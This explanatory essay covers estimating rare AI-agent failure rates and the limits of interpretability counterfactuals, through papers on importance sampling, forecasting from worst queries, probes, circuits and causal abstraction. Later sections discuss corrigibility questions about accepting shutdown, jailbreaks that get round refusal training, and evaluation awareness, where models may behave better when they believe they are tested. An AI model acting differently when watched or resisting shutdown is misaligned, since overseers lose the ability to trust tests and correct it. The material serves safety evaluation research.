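Without a proof, the company can test the agent on a sample of requests. Suppose it runs a million tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is about 5% when p is three in a million. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than three in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would still produce 3,000 failures.

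The company would need three billion tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the agent would fail on average no more than once in a billion uses. At 0.14 seconds each, a thousand chips could run them in about five days. The company would have more difficulty obtaining three billion requests that are a random sample of those the agent will receive.

### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

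Someone who has the weights can sometimes estimate a failure rate with far fewer runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random input text, such as strings of English words or computer code. For each, they estimated how often a network would output a particular token.

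The selected tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Running each network on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution gave the true values. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs, and ordinary random testing with that many runs would usually find no examples.

Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose one request in a million contains a certain phrase, and the agent pays half of those requests at once. The company can put the phrase in half of its test requests. Each test with the phrase then counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, of an ordinary request. If the agent pays at once in 250 of 1,000 tests, all of them with the phrase, the estimated rate is 250 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in two million, which is the true rate.

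The company has to find the phrase first. Wu and Hilton search for promising inputs by using the weights to calculate how changing each input token would affect the target output's score. One version of their method treats the tokens as independent and did better on the smaller networks, while a second accounts for interactions between tokens and did better on the larger ones.

Another method runs the network on random text instead of looking for such inputs, and records the activations just before the final layer. It then splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial examples from 65,536 runs. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true. It did better than random testing but worse than importance sampling.

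Wu and Hilton still consider methods without a search promising, because in some cases no search can succeed. They give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input. It would be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, but easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same networks and input distributions. They point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before comparing them. This can't be done in practice, because the true probabilities are what the methods are meant to estimate. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, since the search had found no input that produced them. A company that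 relied on such an estimate would conclude that a failure was impossible when it could actually happen.

One method estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into more common stages. It begins with many sets of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target output, and makes slightly varied copies of them. It then repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If one in ten sets passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The method assumes a particular distribution for the activations, and its estimates are less accurate when that distribution is wrong.

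The best method depends on how much overestimates matter relative to underestimates. When the two mattered about equally, the new method was more accurate than recombining activations for the one-layer and four-layer networks, and about as accurate for the two-layer one. When underestimates mattered much more, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might prefer that bias.

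All of these tests involve small networks, random text and a single output token. Parulekar and Liu describe other recent methods with different limits. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model would give a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations to make such replies common, then correct the estimate for that change. Another method calculates the distribution of a network's outputs from its weights, without running the network on any examples. So far it works for networks with random weights and simple inputs, but not for trained language models.

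None of these methods supplies the missing input distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing one wide enough to give every possible input at least a small probability. This could help detect a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But a wider distribution makes each dangerous input rarer. If all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ requests were equally likely, a single bad one would have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, while the experiments went no lower than 10⁻⁹.

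### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A language model has some probability of misbehaving on a query even when its actual reply is harmless. Another approach, used in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), is to measure this probability for each test query and study how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

For example, suppose that the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as a power of ten, the chance has gone from an exponent of −6 to −4, which is a third smaller in size. Jones and colleagues assume that the exponent keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The company could therefore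 expect harmful replies at large scale even though it had seen none in testing. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

They first applied it to requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the test queries.

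Jones and colleagues also studied behaviour related to corrigibility. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about matters such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. They tried to forecast the highest probability of the undesirable answer that any prompt would produce. The forecasts were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no prompt in the test had made that answer more likely than the alternative, which is when a forecast is most useful. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

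The largest deployments in these experiments had at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Real systems can receive billions of queries, so the trend would have to continue much further. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution. They acknowledge that adversaries may change their queries in response to the model, but leave that effect to later work.

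## Counterfactuals about a network's concepts and beliefs

If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, its developers may ask whether it would have refused if it had thought the request was harmful. This question keeps the request the same and changes only the network's assessment of it, so running the network on a more obviously harmful request wouldn't answer it. The developers have to decide which of the network's activations amount to thinking that a request is harmful. The weights determine what follows from any change to the activations, but they aren't labeled to show which activations to change.

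A counterfactual about one of a network's concepts can be non-identifiable even when the network is fully known. If two choices of activations fit the evidence about the concept equally well but lead to different outputs, the counterfactual has no unique answer.

### One belief, several possible changes

Suppose a known sender requests a low amount, and the small payment network without a sampler pays at once. Would it still have paid if it had thought the amount was high? Among known senders, h₁ is 1 only for low amounts and h₂ is 1 only for high ones, so we can determine whether the amount is low or high from either hidden neuron alone. If we treat h₁ as the network's belief about the amount and set it to 0, the agent asks, but if we treat h₂ as the belief and set it to 1, the agent still pays.

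We could also change both neurons. The score is then −1.5, the same as for a real request for a high amount, because the inputs affect the score only through these two neurons. But for the same reason, changing both replaces everything the network has computed about the request, including anything it has computed about the sender. Similarly, replacing all the activations at one stage of a large network amounts to running it on another input, and doesn't isolate a single belief.

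Findings from known senders also don't hold for unknown ones. When the sender is unknown, both neurons are 0 for either amount, so the hidden layer contains no information about the amount. Suppose we set h₁ to 1 on an unknown sender's request for a low amount, to make the network "think the amount is low". The score rises from −0.5 to 1.5 and the agent pays, although the amount was already low. The neuron responds to the combination of a known sender and a low amount, and we couldn't learn this from tests on known senders alone.

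### Refusal at three causal levels

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that counterfactual claims about the insides of language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They apply Pearl's three levels to a model that refuses some prompts and can be jailbroken, meaning that a cleverly written prompt gets round its safety training:

| Level | Question | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
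|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Someone can read off refusal from that layer | Whether the model uses this information |
| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often it refuses? | The replacement affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
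| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in that run | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

Their other example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Using activation patching, a researcher replaces the model's layer 5 activations with those from "The Colosseum is in", and the output changes to "Rome". According to Joshi and colleagues, patching carries out only the second of the three steps for computing a counterfactual. It makes the change but lacks the structural model needed to infer the exogenous values and recompute the outcome.

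This objection fails for a deterministic network whose input was recorded. The input is the only exogenous value in the network's own structural causal model (SCM), so no unknown values need to be inferred, and one forward pass gives the result of any specified change to specific activations. The last row of the table is inconsistent with the objection, since it includes a valid conclusion about what would have happened in that run.

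The network's own structural causal model has no variable called "location" or "harmful". Both sides can accept that the network would have answered "Rome" if certain activations at layer 5 had taken particular values. They disagree about whether it would have answered "Rome" if it had thought the tower was in Italy. To support that claim, a researcher must know which activations represent the belief and which others should stay unchanged. To apply the result to other inputs, the researcher must also know whether it holds for them.

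Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the wording goes further than the evidence. They compared the causal level of each claim's method with the level its wording implies. The wording was at a higher level in 53.5% of cases and two levels higher in 12.4%, for example when researchers had only predicted a property from activations but wrote that the model "encodes" it.

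The audit has weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations, and Joshi and colleagues had only 12 of the papers fact-checked. When seven language models classified the same claims, they agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. The result also depends on how one reads ordinary phrases. Joshi and colleagues count "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual language, although a writer may mean only that the information is recoverable, or may be referring to the circuit in question. Without the cases that rest only on such phrases, the share falls to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the papers' findings are untrustworthy.

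### Underspecification

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit one network. One is underspecification, where many explanations account equally well for the same observations. It mainly affects methods that look for information in activations, such as probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations). Among known senders, a probe for the amount could use h₁, h₂ or their difference and be right every time.

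The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Networks with random weights serve the same purpose in AI research as the salmon did in that experiment. If a method finds a meaningful concept in a random network, finding one in a trained network proves little.

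In one such test, the researchers trained probes on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the probes on the trained model beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words, and it survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore succeed even when the network has computed nothing relevant.

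*The Dead Salmons* also defines when an explanation is identifiable. Researchers first make three choices, which together form an interpretability task:

- μ, a probability distribution over the causal questions that the explanation should answer
- E, the set of explanations they allow, such as all probes of a certain kind
- D, a measure of the error between the network's true answer to a question and the explanation's answer

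The score of an explanation e is its average error, L(e) = 𝔼[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)], where the question q comes from μ. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest average error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the permitted explanations as well as on the network. Even when researchers know every weight, the task can have many equally good explanations.

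### Overdetermination

Methods that alter activations avoid some of these problems, but they are vulnerable to overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Suppose a payment agent has two neurons, A and B. Each is 1 if the sender is known and 0 if not, and the agent pays if at least one of them is 1. It pays a known sender. Whether it would have paid had it believed the sender was unknown depends on which neurons make up the belief. If the belief is A alone, we set A to 0, but B is still 1 and the agent still pays. The same happens if the belief is B alone. If the belief is both neurons together, we set both to 0 and the agent asks instead of paying.

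If either of two neurons is enough to produce an effect, an investigator who switches them off one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that the usual tests systematically miss such causes, because they check whether the effect would still have happened without the cause.

Researchers often look instead for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is switched off. In *The Dead Salmons*, a network like this one has three perfect circuits: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats the two neurons alike can break the tie.

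A further experiment can distinguish these circuits. If we set A to 1 when the sender is unknown, the agent pays, but the circuit with only B predicts that it will ask. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result. The task is therefore identifiable if it includes these interventions, but not if it covers only what the agent does on ordinary inputs. An investigator still has to decide whether "thinking the sender is unknown" means that both neurons are off. If A came from the company's records and B from the sender's email address, the investigator might reasonably care about only one of them.

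In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and several consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for xor and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables. They tested these matches with interchange interventions, which give some neurons the values they would have on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

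Whether a counterfactual makes sense can depend on which algorithm the network uses. One way to compute xor is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for a 1 followed by a 0, or a 0 followed by a 1. The question "What would the network have output had it thought that both inputs were 1?" makes sense only for the first algorithm, because the second has no step that checks whether both inputs are 1. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model to find out how many such alternatives there are.

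### What stays fixed

Researchers who change the same activations can still get different answers, depending on whether they let the rest of the network respond. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of a layer in the middle of their network, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost support for the original answer. They measured both the direct effect of each replacement, which holds all the other layers at their original values, and the total effect, which lets later layers react.

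Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, which leads the next-best answer by 5. If the other layers stay as they were, removing the layer's contribution lowers that score by 10 points, and the model gives the other answer. This 10-point drop is the direct effect, which measures how much the layer contributed in the original run. If later layers respond and restore 70% of the loss, the total effect is a drop of only 3 points, and the model's answer stays the same. Both effects are exact, but the total effect shows what the model would have done, because an intervention lets later values respond.

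McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of compensation. Sometimes a later layer increased its own support for the answer. Also, some of the last layers, which normally reduce the score of the most likely token, reduced it less when that token had less support. At layer 23 of 32, this compensation explained 92% of the variation in how later layers changed. These backups appeared even though the model's developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

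The network's reaction also makes it risky to combine two causal findings into one. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a phrase in a request might change activations that seem to represent suspicion, and changing those activations might change the agent's decision. It doesn't follow that the agent would have decided differently without the phrase. Anyone with the weights can check by deleting the phrase and running the network again.

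### Matching algorithms to random networks

Causal abstraction, the approach of Geiger and colleagues, is a stricter way to identify concepts in a network. Researchers propose a simple algorithm with meaningful variables and a map that translates the network's activations into those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as the corresponding change to the activations. If "the request is harmful" were a variable in such an algorithm, the question "What would the model have done if it had thought the request was harmful?" would have a definite meaning.

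Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which maps researchers allow between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that suitable activations at each layer can produce any of the possible outputs. A complicated enough map can then compute the algorithm's variables itself from the information in a layer, and set the activations so that the network gives the output the algorithm requires.

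Sutter and colleagues tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match to the models has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map between algorithm and model, interchange interventions produced the algorithm's predicted result 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

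Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to a perfect match only in the largest model after it had finished training. In another experiment, even the flexible maps no longer gave a good match when the test sentences contained different names from the ones used to fit the maps. So a map can work well on familiar inputs and still be useless for predicting what the model would do on new ones.

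Once someone has specified a map and a change, the forward pass fixes the network's response, even if the network's weights are random. But the response may reflect what the map computes as much as what the network does, and then we can't infer from it what would have happened if the network had held a different belief.

### Proposed remedies

The main remedy for underspecification is to restrict the explanations researchers allow, for instance to linear maps or small circuits. However, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. They also know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even a strict preference for simplicity can leave two explanations tied, as with neurons A and B.

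Comparing a result with random networks takes little compute and catches explanations that would fit any network. Under the test in *The Dead Salmons*, 20 random networks are enough for significance at the usual 5% level if the explanation fits the trained network better than any of them. But passing this test shows only that the explanation captures something the network learned in training, and several incompatible explanations could pass.

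The main remedy for overdetermination is to try more kinds of intervention. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In the example with A and B, we knew which interventions would distinguish the explanations. But backup pathways in a large network may be active only in some contexts, and finding an intervention that reveals them is an unsolved problem.

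Joshi and colleagues also recommend methods from causal representation learning, which studies when one can recover meaningful variables from data. Some of these methods guarantee that the variables they recover are unique if the data varies enough. No such method can separate a text's topic from its mood, for example, if the two always change together. Even a unique variable may not be one the network uses, so researchers still have to intervene to check.

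Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers making causal claims should state their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if it were false. They give the example of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers often assume these features are the network's real units. But when other researchers trained autoencoders of two sizes on the same data, about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one.

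Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of 30 papers, but their coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether the main text has one. Their closer look at ten papers is better evidence, since none had such a section, although six discussed some assumptions. Stating assumptions lets readers judge a claim, but it doesn't make the answer unique.

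*The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers who can't narrow the explanations to one should report the whole set. That set can be enough to answer a question about a single case. Suppose a known sender requests a high amount and the small payment network asks. Would it still have asked if it had thought the sender was unknown? An unknown sender would leave both h₁ and h₂ at 0. In this case h₁ is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, and setting h₂ to 0 gives a score of −0.5. Whether h₁, h₂ or both represent the belief, the agent would still ask, so the counterfactual is identifiable even though the location of the belief is not.

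### Would a model have acted the same outside a test?

Developers test models before release, but a model that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The evaluator would have liked to know what the model would have done if it had not believed this.

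To look for this belief, Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt like "You are talking to a real user" and one like "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They recorded the activations at the last token and averaged the differences between the two versions, which gave a direction in activation space from testing to real use. They then checked whether this direction could distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty test. In each of six models with 7 billion to 49 billion weights, the direction at one or more layers ranked a real conversation and a test question correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At some other layers, it did worse than guessing.

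In the experiment relevant to the counterfactual, they shifted four models' activations along this direction while the models answered 1,000 questions from the honesty test. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored each reply from 0 to 3 for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Shifting the activations towards testing raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Shifting them towards real use did not consistently lower it.

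The experiment shows that changing these activations can change what a model writes about being tested. It doesn't show whether the model would have acted differently, because the scores measure signs of awareness, not whether the answers were honest. Answering the evaluator's question also requires removing the belief, and the experiment could reveal little about that because at least 93.9% of each model's replies already scored 0 without any shift, which left almost nothing to reduce.

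A natural next experiment would score the honesty of each reply with and without the shift, using the same random draws. For each recorded question, this would establish exactly what the model would have written with the shifted activations. The earlier difficulties would remain, however:

- **The concept:** The direction may represent something other than a belief about being tested. For individual questions, its values had little connection with what the models wrote about tests, and in four of the six models the strongest correlation was no higher than for random directions.
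- **What stays fixed:** The prompt still contains whatever made it look like a test, and later layers can respond to it again. At full strength, the shift is also as large as a typical set of activations, and strong shifts made one model return empty replies.
- **Other inputs:** Real requests differ from test questions in many ways besides not being tests, so removing the belief on a test question doesn't turn it into a real request.

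The payment company could run into the same problems. Suppose it tests its agent with invented invoices, all for round amounts. A direction that separates these invoices from real ones might represent round amounts instead of testing. Removing that direction would show how the agent treats an invoice when it doesn't register that the amount is round, and some real suppliers charge round amounts too.

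If the company wants to know how a new version of its agent would behave in real use, it can run that version on recorded real requests, without having to work out whether the agent believes it is being tested. The network can detect a test only through its input, so it can't distinguish a recorded request from a live one if every token is the same. But if the new version does something the old one did not, such as asking the supplier for a missing document, the recording has no reply to give it. The company then has to invent one, and the agent may respond to it as it would in a test.
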